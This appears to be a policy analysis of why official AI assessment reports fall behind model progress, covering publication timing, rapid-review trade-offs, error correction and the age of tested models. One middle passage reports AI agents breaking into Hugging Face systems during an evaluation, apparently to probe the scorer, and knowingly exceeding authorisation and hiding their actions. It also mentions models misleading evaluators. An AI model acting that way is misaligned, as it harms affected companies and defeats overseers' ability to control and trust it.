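The formula assumes smooth growth, but capability jumps when companies release new models. For the nine weeks between the 2026 edition's cut-off and its publication, the formula predicts growth by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its series during those weeks, and the actual gap at publication was more than twofold.

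Including the first term, a, removes most of the discrepancy. If the report's figure came from GPT-5, the evidence was already almost four months old at the cut-off. The formula then gives growth by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8, and the actual ratio was about 2.2. The short gap between cut-off and publication made the report look more current than it was.

Progress is also uneven across subjects. A doubling time measured on software tasks doesn't show how quickly AI is improving at household chores or translation into Tigrinya, and the reports' older statements about those two abilities have held up well. A time horizon six times as long also doesn't mean that AI poses six times the risk or will replace six times as many workers. A reader who applied one multiplier to every chapter would correct some of them far too much.

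Some readers don't need to know the current level of capability. A finance ministry deciding whether to hire its first AI specialists mainly needs to know that capability is rising fast, which it could have learned from the 2025 edition at any point in the year. But a regulator who wants a rule to apply above a certain level of cyber capability needs to know how capable the best models are now, and a sixfold error could make the rule useless.

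Descriptions of how companies work also tend to stay useful longer than test scores. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a question-and-answer assessment from October 2024, explains how developers test their models, monitor them after release and try to break their safeguards. An official could still use much of that explanation after several new models had come out. The same assessment refers to a developer with more than 200 million weekly users, a figure that was bound to go out of date quickly.

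### Who sets the dates

International summits have set the calendar of the International AI Safety Report from the start. The UK government planned two publications for 2024, in the second and fourth quarters. Bengio recounts that the interim version was ready for the Seoul summit in May. The full version missed its target by about a month but came out before the Paris summit in February 2025. The next edition was due in early 2026, ahead of the summit in India, according to *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a November 2025 press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP.

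Governments have good reasons to tie the report to a summit. A summit gives a hundred contributors a deadline that ministers care about, which may be why the 2025 edition slipped by only a month. It also gets officials to read the report while the evidence is fresh. The long wait between summits is therefore a bigger problem than the link to them. Nine months passed between the Seoul and Paris summits, and a year between Paris and India, while AI companies released new models on their own schedules.

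The chair of the International AI Safety Report may not be able to change its publication dates alone. The UK's rules for the first two texts gave him the final say on content but set the publication dates. The UK government has agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a long-term home. Those governments would probably have to agree to a different calendar.

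The General Assembly set the UN panel's main deadline by requiring it to present an annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all countries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had recommended tying the panel's reporting to the Dialogue and having its working groups report twice a year. Under that proposal, each group could have released a preliminary draft as soon as its members approved it. The panel can already publish more than once a year without the Assembly's permission by issuing thematic briefs, and it can update the Assembly up to twice a year.

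Budgets constrain the schedules of the American studies. The National Academies agree on a study's cost and length together, so a committee that wants three more months to add new evidence may have to ask the sponsor for more money. Congress decides most of what GAO works on. GAO says it spent 97% of its project resources in fiscal year 2018 on work that Congress had requested or the law required. Congress sometimes requests reports through the budget process. GAO wrote its March 2025 account of its science work partly to answer requests in committee reports on the 2025 budget.

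The 97% figure covers all of GAO's work, including routine audits, so it may understate the agency's freedom over technology assessments. By 2025, GAO was saying that it often starts these assessments on its own initiative to anticipate what several committees will need. It could therefore begin an AI assessment before anyone in Congress asks for one.

Even a body with full control of its dates could not avoid new models by waiting for a gap between releases. Between April 2025 and May 2026, METR's series gained a new leading model on average at least once every 130 days or so, so a two-month period between cut-off and publication has roughly even odds of including one. If Bengio had postponed the 2025 edition to revise its chapters for o3, the writers would have needed months for new drafts and another round of review, and the report would have missed the Paris summit. By then, they might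 well have had another model to add.

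## What faster reporting costs in accuracy

No publication date could have kept the 2025 edition ahead of new models, but its writers now publish shorter texts more often, as does the UN panel. Fewer people check these texts, and in less time. The formats are too new for anyone to know how many extra errors this causes, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, intelligence and climate science.

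### Shorter texts between full reports

The quickest format is a late addendum, like the note on o3 that Bengio put at the front of the 2025 edition. Nobody else had to agree to it, so he finished it within six weeks of OpenAI's announcement, but it carried only his authority.

The Key Updates involve more people. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explained that AI can change significantly within months, sometimes weeks, which is too fast for a yearly publication. It covered new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cyber security, jobs and human oversight. A month later, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management.

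Eighteen people wrote the first update and 13 wrote the second. The government nominees gave technical feedback on both, and 23 senior advisers could also do so. But neither update had the separate group of company and civil society reviewers who commented on the 2026 edition. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article about the first update, that they wanted to keep the full report's standards, expert input and international backing.

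The first update did get important evidence to officials sooner. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of software tasks the best models could complete half the time had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. The full edition gave the same two-hour figure 111 days later.

Some of the update's other figures were cautious. It reported that the best models solved "over 60%" of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, based on data from Epoch AI. OpenAI had claimed about 75% for GPT-5 in August. Different test conditions can explain such a gap, and a public body has good reasons to prefer an outside measurement to a company's own. But publishing faster would not have raised the figure, because the publication schedule was not why it was lower. The second update did not revisit capabilities, so officials had no new assessment of them from October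 to February.

The equivalent from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the thematic brief. In July 2026 the panel said it would write briefs on pressing issues as they arose, and named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first brief, which is instead about how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The International AI Safety Report does not appear to have issued an update between July and early October 2026.

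The panel published the brief on 21 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood released their investigations of the incident on 26 August, although its members may have started work earlier. The panel released the text as an "advance unedited version" as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. A diplomatic meeting probably set the date again, but this time it led the panel to publish sooner.

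The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's plan would have produced reports more regularly, twice a year. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) described four working groups of 15 to 20 experts that would meet every two weeks. A group could also write an ad hoc report in less than six months, on a subject its chair chose.

Much of the time saved would come from requiring fewer people to agree. A working group would need consensus among its own members, but its report would then need only a two-thirds vote of the panel's main expert committee. The annual report would need consensus from the whole committee and approval from the proposed Advisory Council. Morse and colleagues also wanted writers to include every credible position so that they could publish without settling each dispute. Up to three members of each group could have ties to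 industry, which would give the group more recent information but make it somewhat less independent.

With a doubling time of four to seven months, a report in use for twelve months misses growth of 3.3 to 8 times. Replacing it after six months would have reduced that to 1.8 to 2.8 times, provided that 60 to 80 busy experts had kept to the schedule. Readers might also have quoted the preliminary drafts as if they were final.

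### What medicine has learned about speed

Doctors have studied this trade-off for longer than anyone writing about AI. They rely on systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question by a fixed method and often combine their results. *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005. It looked for signs that a review needed updating, such as a result that gained or lost statistical significance, a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect, or new evidence of harm.

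The median review lasted 5.5 years before such a sign appeared. But 23% of reviews had one within two years, 15% had one within a year, and 7% were already out of date when they were published. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows by 50% in about ten weeks, and one that doubles every seven months grows that much in about four months. The comparison is rough, because a drug's effect has no upward trend and AI capability does. Even so, medicine developed its fast methods for evidence that goes out of date far more slowly than evidence about AI capability.

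One of these methods is the rapid review, in which researchers take shortcuts, such as searching only one database or leaving out small trials, to finish in weeks or months. In *Rapid Reviews May Produce Different Results to Systematic Reviews*, Marshall and colleagues (2019) tested such shortcuts by recalculating the main results of 2,512 reviews from Cochrane, a network that produces medical reviews. Searching only PubMed, a large free database, changed the results least, but it still changed the estimated effect at least slightly in 19% of cases. Depending on the shortcut, between 6.5% and 38.6% of results gained or lost statistical significance. Marshall and colleagues found no sign that the shortcuts pushed results in one direction.

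Shortcuts change a review's conclusions less than its numbers. In *Abbreviated Literature Searches Were Viable Alternatives to Comprehensive Searches* (2018), Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues examined 60 Cochrane reviews. When they simulated searching one database plus either a second database or the reference lists of known papers, only about 2% of conclusions reversed, with a plausible range of 0% to 9%. More often, the remaining evidence would have left the reviewers less certain. In a survey, *Trading Certainty for Speed* (2017), Wagner and colleagues asked guideline writers and health decision makers how much extra risk of a wrong answer they would accept from a rapid review. The median reply was 10%.

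On those figures, the time a rapid review saves is often worth the lost accuracy. That may be less true of an AI update, because its errors are likely to be of a different kind. A rushed medical review mainly leaves out trials, and the ones it includes have usually passed a journal's checks. But an AI report written in a hurry may include a company's claim about its newest model before anyone outside the company has repeated the test. Because companies have a commercial interest in good scores, these errors could easily tend to overstate what the models can do.

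A living review avoids the choice between fast and slow reporting because its team keeps updating it, searching for new studies every month or every few months and adding what it finds. *Feasibility and Acceptability of Living Systematic Reviews* (Millard et al., 2019) followed six of these reviews. The teams screened between three and 300 papers a month, which took from five minutes to 32 hours. They were enthusiastic, but they struggled with journals' publishing procedures and worried about long-term funding.

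Each of those reviews covered a much narrower subject than an AI report does. The United Nations panel's preliminary report cites more than 380 sources, on subjects from crop forecasts to child safety, and keeping all of that current would take a permanent staff. Keeping a table of twenty benchmark scores current would take about as much work as updating one of the smaller medical reviews.

### A rushed estimate and a slow mistake

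The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons is a well-known cautionary example of hurried official work. Senators asked for it in September, shortly before they voted on war, and the intelligence agencies finished it in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, inspectors found neither stockpiles nor a revived nuclear programme.

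The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the short deadline did not cause the fundamental flaws in the intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, though more time might have let analysts correct minor inaccuracies. Analysts had long assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons, and this assumption shaped how they interpreted ambiguous evidence. They also based new judgments on old ones without accounting for the uncertainty in the old ones. For the claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories, they relied heavily on one Iraqi source, code-named Curveball, whom American analysts had not been able to question. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb criticised much the same failings in 2005.

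An extra month of drafting would have corrected few of the errors in the Iraq estimate unless it had brought new evidence or a reviewer willing to challenge the main assumption. Agencies could still disagree under the deadline. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its dissent on the nuclear programme in the estimate, and the Energy Department's experts disputed that Iraq wanted its aluminium tubes for enriching uranium.

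This case is weak support for giving the same people the same evidence and a later deadline. Haste may still have done harm, because people who are short of time tend to reuse what they have already written, and the agencies had years of earlier assessments to reuse. We also can't tell from one case how often quick estimates go wrong.

The IPCC had years to prepare its 2007 assessment, and experts and governments reviewed it, but its chapter on Asia still wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The date came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. Glaciologists knew that ice so thick could not melt that quickly.

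Some reviewers questioned the passage before publication. The InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies that examined the IPCC's procedures in 2010, found that the chapter's authors had not dealt properly with those comments. The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010, almost three years after the volume came out. The claim did not appear in the summary for policymakers, so governments did not test it during their line-by-line approval.

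A month would have been plenty of time to trace the glacier date to its source. Curveball's story was harder to check, and the analysts who doubted him could not settle the matter from their desks. The length of the process did not decide whether the error was caught in either case. Giving one person the job of tracing each important claim to its origin, and the power to hold up the text until the authors replied, would have helped more.

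### When it pays to wait for a correction

AI measurements contain errors too, and here it is possible to calculate how long a report should wait for someone to find them. In March 2026 METR corrected the statistical mistake in its time-horizon series, which reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A figure that falls by 20% was 25% too high, since 1/0.8 = 1.25. Let e be the proportion by which a correction reduces a figure, and d the doubling time. Progress then makes up the difference in

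w = d × log₂(1 / (1 − e)).

With e = 0.2 and d = 4 months, w is 1.3 months, or about 5.6 weeks. A secretariat that publishes at once overstates the horizon by 25%. If it waits 5.6 weeks for the corrected figure and adds no newer results, it publishes a number that was right when METR measured it but is now too low by the same factor. Waiting any longer produces a larger error than publishing the uncorrected figure at once.

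| Correction reduces the figure by | Break-even wait if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Break-even wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 weeks | 4.6 weeks |
| 20% | 5.6 weeks | 9.8 weeks |
| 50% | 17 weeks | 30 weeks |

METR had published the affected table on 29 January, about five weeks before the correction. A secretariat that delayed its report until the correction would have roughly broken even at the faster rate of progress. But in January it couldn't have known that the table contained a mistake, or when METR would find it. If a figure has only a 50% chance of containing a 20% error, the break-even wait falls from 5.6 weeks to 2.8, even if waiting is certain to reveal any error.

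The error was also small compared with the usual uncertainty in these measurements. The 95% confidence interval around METR's GPT-5 estimate ran from about one hour to almost four and a half hours. Waiting for a correction does not narrow that range, but a report can print it next to the estimate in one line.

This arithmetic treats an overstatement and an understatement of the same size as equally bad, and a report's authors may reasonably disagree. Readers forgive a figure that has become outdated, but one that was wrong when published gives critics a reason to distrust the rest of the report. The glacier date was one claim in a volume of more than 900 pages, and together with other controversies it led to an outside review of the whole IPCC. So it may be worth waiting longer than the table suggests for a number that will be in the headlines. The IPCC responded by adopting a formal procedure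 for correcting errors. Such a procedure is a less burdensome safeguard than delay, and a frequently updated report would need one from the start.

Errors in a test can stay hidden long after researchers start citing its scores. Researchers had been citing scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, since November 2024. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An official body that waited for the corrected version would have gone 19 months without using FrontierMath scores.

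The UN panel published its own FrontierMath figures 19 days after the correction, and they probably come from the corrected test. The panel gives a best score of 19% for January 2025, while Bengio and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the best score had been about 10% at the beginning of that year. A model's old score doesn't normally rise, so Epoch had most likely marked the answers again. The panel's latest score of 88% also suggests that it used the corrected test, because that score would be hard to reach on a test with so many faulty problems. This is an inference, since different test conditions or levels of difficulty could explain some of the gap between 10% and 19%, and the panel's chart has no data after spring 2026.

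If it is right, the panel updated these numbers within three weeks of publication, which few committees of 40 people could manage. But the panel didn't mention the correction beside the scores, so an official who remembered the older figure couldn't have told why it had nearly doubled. The nine-point difference equals about two months of progress at the average rate between January 2025 and spring 2026.

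The correction also weakens one piece of evidence that experts had underestimated progress. They had given even odds that AI would reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, presumably with the original problems in mind. If the faulty problems caused Epoch to mark right answers wrong, 75% was harder to reach on the old test than on the new one. The experts would still have been too cautious, but by less than comparing 75% with 88% suggests.

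### What can be revised quickly

Measured capabilities are best suited to quick revision. A good entry names the model, the test, who ran it and when. If the score turns out to be wrong, the authors can replace it and record the change. A reader can also ignore one bad score more easily than a bad explanation that runs through the whole text.

Statements that something has not happened, or that AI can't do it, also need quick revision, because one good counterexample is enough to overturn them. In the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that evidence of models misleading their evaluators came mainly from laboratory settings. Eleven months later, Bengio said in the announcement from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Officials could have learned this from a short notice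 as soon as the investigators had established the facts.

It takes longer to find out why something happened than what happened. Some facts in the panel's brief are easy to state and correct, such as the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* repeats those figures. The panel's explanation is harder to check. The panel says the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity, and adds a graver concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

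Poor security and training may both have contributed, but they call for different rules. A regulator could require better isolation of test systems if poor security was the main cause, but isolation would only contain the problem if the main cause was training. The panel identified failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. One incident can't show how much each cause contributed. To find out, researchers would have to train models in different ways and compare how they behave under the same conditions.

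Even the agents' aims are open to interpretation. ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026) quotes the panel, in Spanish, as calling the agents' conduct malicious because they identified the actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning, went ahead anyway and tried to hide them. METR had concluded in August that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The two accounts are compatible, but "malicious" is a stronger description than METR's, and introducing it in an unedited text is risky.

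In its larger claims, the panel separated what the incident shows from what might happen later, and it didn't predict a severe loss of control. Little of that caution reached the public. The announcement also contained the line that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", which Common Dreams put in its headline and dpa-AFX in its first sentence. A later edition can soften the wording, but few people who read the news reports will see the change.

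There is still a case for publishing causal judgments early. In its July report, the panel warned that by the time evidence is clear "it may be too late to act on it", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Governments were already acting in September, when 22 countries adopted a declaration on the day of the brief that AI must remain under human control, dpa-AFX reported. If the panel had waited for researchers to settle the question, those governments would have relied on someone else's guess. An early judgment is useful if the authors say how confident they are, set out the rival explanation and name the evidence that would change their minds.

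More frequent publication would add very little to many claims about harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that people need time to fit AI into their work, and that researchers then need time to collect data on productivity and revenue. A monthly revision of a chapter on jobs would mostly record noise. The risk from biological weapons is even harder to measure. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help someone build such a weapon. An update can report that precaution within days, but learning how much the models help would take careful experiments with human participants.

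## Why the published research is already behind

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's reports summarise other people's research, so they would be behind even if they were published on the day of their evidence cut-off. The research is already out of date by then because journals take months to publish it and researchers often test models that are already old.

### From test to citation

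Suppose a hospital team finishes testing GPT-4o on 15 January 2025, eight months after OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024. The team takes two months to write a paper and sends it to a journal. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of which models researchers test, uses a typical time from submission to publication of 189 days in medicine, 155 in coding and 231 in education. The table shows the paper's path into the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covered evidence published before December 2025.

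| Stage | Date | Age of the result | Age of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ends | 15 January 2025 | 0 | 8 months |
| Team submits the paper | 15 March 2025 | 2 months | 10 months |
| Journal publishes it | 20 September 2025 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Report's evidence cut-off | 30 November 2025 | 10 months | 19 months |
| Report comes out | 3 February 2026 | 13 months | 21 months |

The team could have put the paper online in March as a preprint, a version that no journal has reviewed yet. This result would have been just as old by December, but accepting preprints would have let the report's writers use later tests. With the same writing and publishing times, a test had to end by late March 2025 to appear in a journal by the December cut-off, or by late September to appear as a preprint. GPT-5 came out in August, so writers who accepted only journal papers would have missed nearly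 all medical tests of it.

Journals are sometimes much quicker. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Seok and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks, and the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* accepted it 58 days after submission. But a review adds another delay because it can only cover studies that have already appeared, and an official report that cites the review is two steps removed from those studies.

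### What the Frontier Lag audit measured

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a large index of academic work, for papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. The papers cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and many come from other fields.

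Each paper's gap is the difference in score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between the best model available to the public at the time of the test and the most capable model the researchers tested. If a team tested a model that scored 135 when the best one scored 145, the gap is ten points. The gap could be calculated for 12,668 papers.

The median gap was 10.45 points. That is about eight months of progress at the UN panel's figure for the recent rate, about 15 points a year. It is ten months at Gringras and Salahshoor's slower estimate of 12.5 points a year, averaged from March 2023 to April 2026. About one paper in six tested the best public model.

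The gap grew by about 4 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year, so the models in the papers improved roughly two thirds as fast as the best ones. The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024, and 14.01 for 2025 onwards. GPT-4o was still the model most often tested in papers from the first quarter of 2026, when it was nearly two years old.

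Many authors also described their results too broadly. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that in 52.5% of abstracts, researchers who had tested particular models drew a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general. This became more common over the period. A civil servant who reads "AI struggles with legal reasoning" in an abstract has no reason to suspect that the researchers tested a cheap model from two years ago.

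Results also depend on test settings. Many newer models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through intermediate steps before answering, and they usually do better on hard problems with it on. Gringras and Salahshoor found that, among the papers that tested such models and whose full text they could process, only 21% reported whether the mode was on. If a paper leaves this out, a report's writers can't look it up elsewhere, as they can a model's release date.

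### How far to trust the ten points

The headline figure depends heavily on assumed test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor found a stated test date in only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full. For nearly all the others, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable ECI score, the median gap was just 3.52 points, or about three months.

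Authors careful enough to give a date may be more likely to use a recent model, so 3.52 could be too low for the literature as a whole. The 180 days may also be too short. If the undated tests took place a year before publication, the overall median falls to 3.83 points, close to the figure for the dated papers.

This uncertainty matters less to someone who wants to cite the papers. If researchers tested a model earlier, it was closer to the frontier at the time but had longer to fall behind before the paper came out. With the assumed delay set to zero, the median gap is 14.84 points, which is roughly the distance from the frontier on publication day. That is about a year of progress at the recent rate, regardless of how much came from the choice of model and how much from slow publishing.

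The name "ChatGPT" is a more serious problem, because OpenAI has used it for many models. When a paper gave no version, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early and weak one. If these papers had used the best model available in ChatGPT at the time, the median gap would fall to 2.21 points. The median gap is 7.49 points if every paper with an unversioned mention is left out.

The full texts suggest that the truth lies between these assumptions. In 189 papers, the abstract gave only an unversioned "ChatGPT" but the full text named the model. The GPT-3.5 assumption overstated the gap for 119 of these papers and got its size right for the other 70. The opposite assumption understates the gap, since researchers often used a model older than the best one available.

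A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read and sorted the papers. Two people also labelled a sample, and Gringras and Salahshoor's preregistered plan required them to stop and fix their method if the two labellers agreed too little. The labellers' agreement score for identifying each paper's main model was 0.68, below the required 0.80, but the study went ahead because the check as the researchers ran it gave a higher number. The headline result probably holds despite this mistake, since the median is 10.45 using the least outdated model listed in each paper and 14.01 using the most outdated.

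None of this shows that the papers reached wrong conclusions, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and a newer model might fail at the same tasks. They also expected papers with negative verdicts on AI to have larger gaps than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference overall. So the audit weakly supports the idea that old models make the research too pessimistic.

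The audit also covers applied research in general, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not check which of the papers are cited in official reports. A summary of AI progress that relies on METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's data avoids most of the problem. It is harder to avoid in a chapter on how AI performs in hospitals or schools, because much of the evidence there comes from the kind of study the audit covers.

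### Medicine has the same problem

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measures the delay in time instead of ECI points. The researchers collected 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research, and compared each paper's publication date with the release date of the newest model named in its title or abstract. The average difference rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. They could calculate it for only about half the records, because the rest named no model they could date.

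Some of this increase would have happened even if researchers had kept using the same models, because those models get older every month. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that switching to newer models offset 56% of the ageing that would otherwise have occurred. Gringras and Salahshoor also found a growing lag, though the two studies used different databases and measures.

The most rigorous studies used the oldest models. In the median randomised trial, the newest model tested was 21 months old at publication, compared with three months in the median preprint. This is awkward for writers of official reports, because a randomised trial is normally the best evidence of whether a tool helps doctors or patients.

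Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that this difference comes mainly from the choice of model rather than from slow research. They point out that 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than preprints. If they are right, researchers could fix much of the problem by choosing newer models, without being less careful.

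The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Bin Tareaf and colleagues date each model family by its latest release at the time of publication, regardless of which version the researchers used. A two-year trial of the original GPT-4 and a two-week test of a later GPT-4 therefore get the same lag if they appear in the same quarter. This removes most of the effect of slow research from the comparison, which also includes only 22 trials.

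Slow research can also explain the 62%. A team that chose GPT-3.5 when it was new and published two years later would count as having tested a discontinued family. Choosing a newer model would help some teams, but a trial takes one to two years from design to publication, so even a team that picked the best model available when it designed the trial would publish results for a model at least a year old.

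### What the 2026 report accepted as evidence

The 2026 International AI Safety Report draws on more than journal articles. In the chapter on current capabilities, Bengio and colleagues cite 88 sources, 32 of them marked with an asterisk. The asterisks appear to indicate work from AI companies, since they accompany systems such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics.

Companies supply a larger share of the evidence on what AI can do than on what it can't. In the part on abilities, 14 of the 33 sources have an asterisk, including 9 of 10 in the opening paragraph on expert-level scores and image and video generation. In the part on limitations, 8 of 30 do. Companies publish quickly and like to publicise good results, while outside researchers do most of the work on failures and often need longer. The part on limitations could therefore describe older models than the part on abilities.

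That would make AI look weaker than it was if newer models had already overcome some of the failures. But there is little sign that they had overcome the best-known failures, which were still on the UN panel's list five months later.

The age of a result is often hard to tell from the chapter. The table shows what Bengio and colleagues state about nine of the chapter's claims, chosen to cover different subjects.

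| Claim | Asterisk | Model and date given in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on a graduate-level science test | Yes | Neither |
| Gold-medal scores at the mathematics olympiad | No | The two developers and the month |
| Half of software tasks of just over two hours | No | Neither |
| More accurate diagnoses than doctors in some simulations | No | Neither |
| Experienced programmers 19% slower with AI | No | Neither |
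| 79% on American culture, 12% on Ethiopian | No | Neither |
| Irrelevant details lower accuracy in mathematics | Yes | Neither |
| Robots follow simple commands in unfamiliar rooms | Yes | Two models, no date |
| Chart of benchmark scores | No | Dates up to November 2025 |

Six of the nine claims give neither the model tested nor the test date. A reader could look for these in the references, but few officials will, and many of the papers may not give a test date either.

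The missing details can change how a reader should use a claim. The 19% slowdown comes from a randomised trial METR ran in the first half of 2025, in which the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 on the ECI in the data Gringras and Salahshoor used. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in METR's series when the report came out, scores 149.9, a difference of about six months of progress. The trial may still be the best evidence on its question, but a ministry deciding whether to buy coding tools in 2026 needed to know which tools the programmers had used.

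Bengio and colleagues write that no single, continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities exists, and they describe existing reviews, including their own, as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field".

### Accepting preprints and company documents

Speed is a strong argument for preprints. Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of 2.91 ECI points for papers on arXiv, a preprint server, and 12.63 for journal papers. The difference at the time of testing is probably smaller, because they assumed the same 180-day delay for both. A preprint can appear within weeks of a test, so many preprint authors may have had better models available than the calculation assumes. Fields also differ in how much they use preprints.

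Journal review does not guarantee that readers can identify the model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version number, access date or similar detail in 77% of preprints that named a model, but in only 50% of randomised trials. They searched only titles and abstracts, so some trials may give the version in the full text. On this point, at least, a report's writers would lose little by accepting preprints.

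Reports that relied on preprints would lose the journal's check on methods. The IPCC's false glacier date, for example, came from a WWF report that no journal had reviewed. Official reports have their own reviewers, who could examine a few important preprints closely. But Bengio and colleagues cite 88 sources in one chapter, so it would be sensible for reviewers to concentrate on the preprints behind the main findings.

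Company documents are often the only evidence about a model in its first weeks, so leaving them out would make a report noticeably more out of date. Official reports already rely on them, even though the companies have an interest in good scores, so they need clear labels. A short phrase such as "according to OpenAI, which tested its own model" makes that interest clear, whereas an asterisk is easy to miss.

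### Naming the model and the date

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist for researchers, including the exact model version, the test date, the tools the model could use and the wording of the prompts. They want journals to reject without review any paper that omits one or more of three items: the exact version, the level of AI the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning mode was on. They estimate that this would add about two sentences to a typical paper.

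Those three items do not include the test date, which drafters of an official report need most to work out how old a result is. A separate specification of the same checklist requires both the date and the version, and Gringras and Salahshoor say they have not yet reconciled the specification with the checklist. Requiring both is better for anyone who wants to cite the research later.

A checklist may not change much by itself. CONSORT-AI, a set of reporting rules for clinical trials of AI, has listed the algorithm's version as an item to report since 2020, but many trial abstracts still omit it. Journals would have to enforce the rules. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders could also pay for access to newer models, but do not estimate how much this would narrow the gap.

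Without waiting for journals, official writers could put the model and test date beside each capability claim, as in "GPT-5, tested August 2025". At about 30 characters each, labels for all 88 sources in the chapter would fill less than a page. When a paper gives no test date, the writers could use the model's release date, since nobody outside the company is likely to have tested it much earlier. If they can't identify the model either, they should say so.

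The labels would make the text slightly harder to read, and someone would have to check them. They would also reveal how old some of the evidence is, which could be embarrassing in a report meant to present the latest science. But adding them would not require anyone to agree on a new judgment, so it is among the easiest improvements to make.

### Running the tests again

Labels show that a result is old, but someone has to repeat the test on a current model to find out whether the result still holds. This is fairly easy for an exam with fixed questions and automatic marking, if the original researchers share their materials. At METR's pace of one to two weeks or more per model, a secretariat could plausibly arrange a few repeats in the last two months before its cut-off.

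Repeating a trial with doctors or programmers requires new participants, and by the time it finishes, newer models will have come out. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through. The results would then apply to more than one model, but fewer participants would use each model, making it harder to detect a small benefit or a rare harm.

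Repeating tests would also make the report a source of new evidence. The International AI Safety Report presents itself as a synthesis of existing research, and its writers can judge other people's results without defending their own. The UK's AI Security Institute provides some of the secretariat's staff, so if the secretariat ran the tests, the institute would be producing evidence for a report it also helps to coordinate. Paying university teams to run the tests would better protect the report's independence, but they would need contracts and money well before the cut-off, and permission to use the models.

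## Experts who cannot test the newest models

Nearly all the writers of the International AI Safety Report work for universities, research institutes or non-profits, and none work for AI companies. They can test a new model before its release only if the developer gives them special permission. The evidence is mixed on whether more access would reduce the lag.

### Who writes and who reviews

The table counts the writers of both full editions by employer, using the contributor lists that Bengio and colleagues published. It includes lead writers and chapter leads but not the chair or the advisers.

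| Employer | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 17 | 14 |
| Research institutes, think tanks, non-profits and similar bodies | 12 | 17 |
| None (independent) | 1 | 2 |
| AI companies | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 33 |

A few of these experts may see models early. Charlotte Stix, one of the 2026 writers, works at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour and has examined some of them before release. But evaluators under a confidentiality agreement normally can't put their results in someone else's report until the developer allows it.

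Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition and 18 reviewed the 2026 edition, when OpenAI joined the list of reviewers. Some reviewers, such as Deloitte, don't build frontier models. DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI try to, but neither is on either list.

The chapters would probably have missed o3 even if OpenAI had taken part in 2025, because a company is unlikely to reveal an unannounced product in its comments on an outside group's draft.

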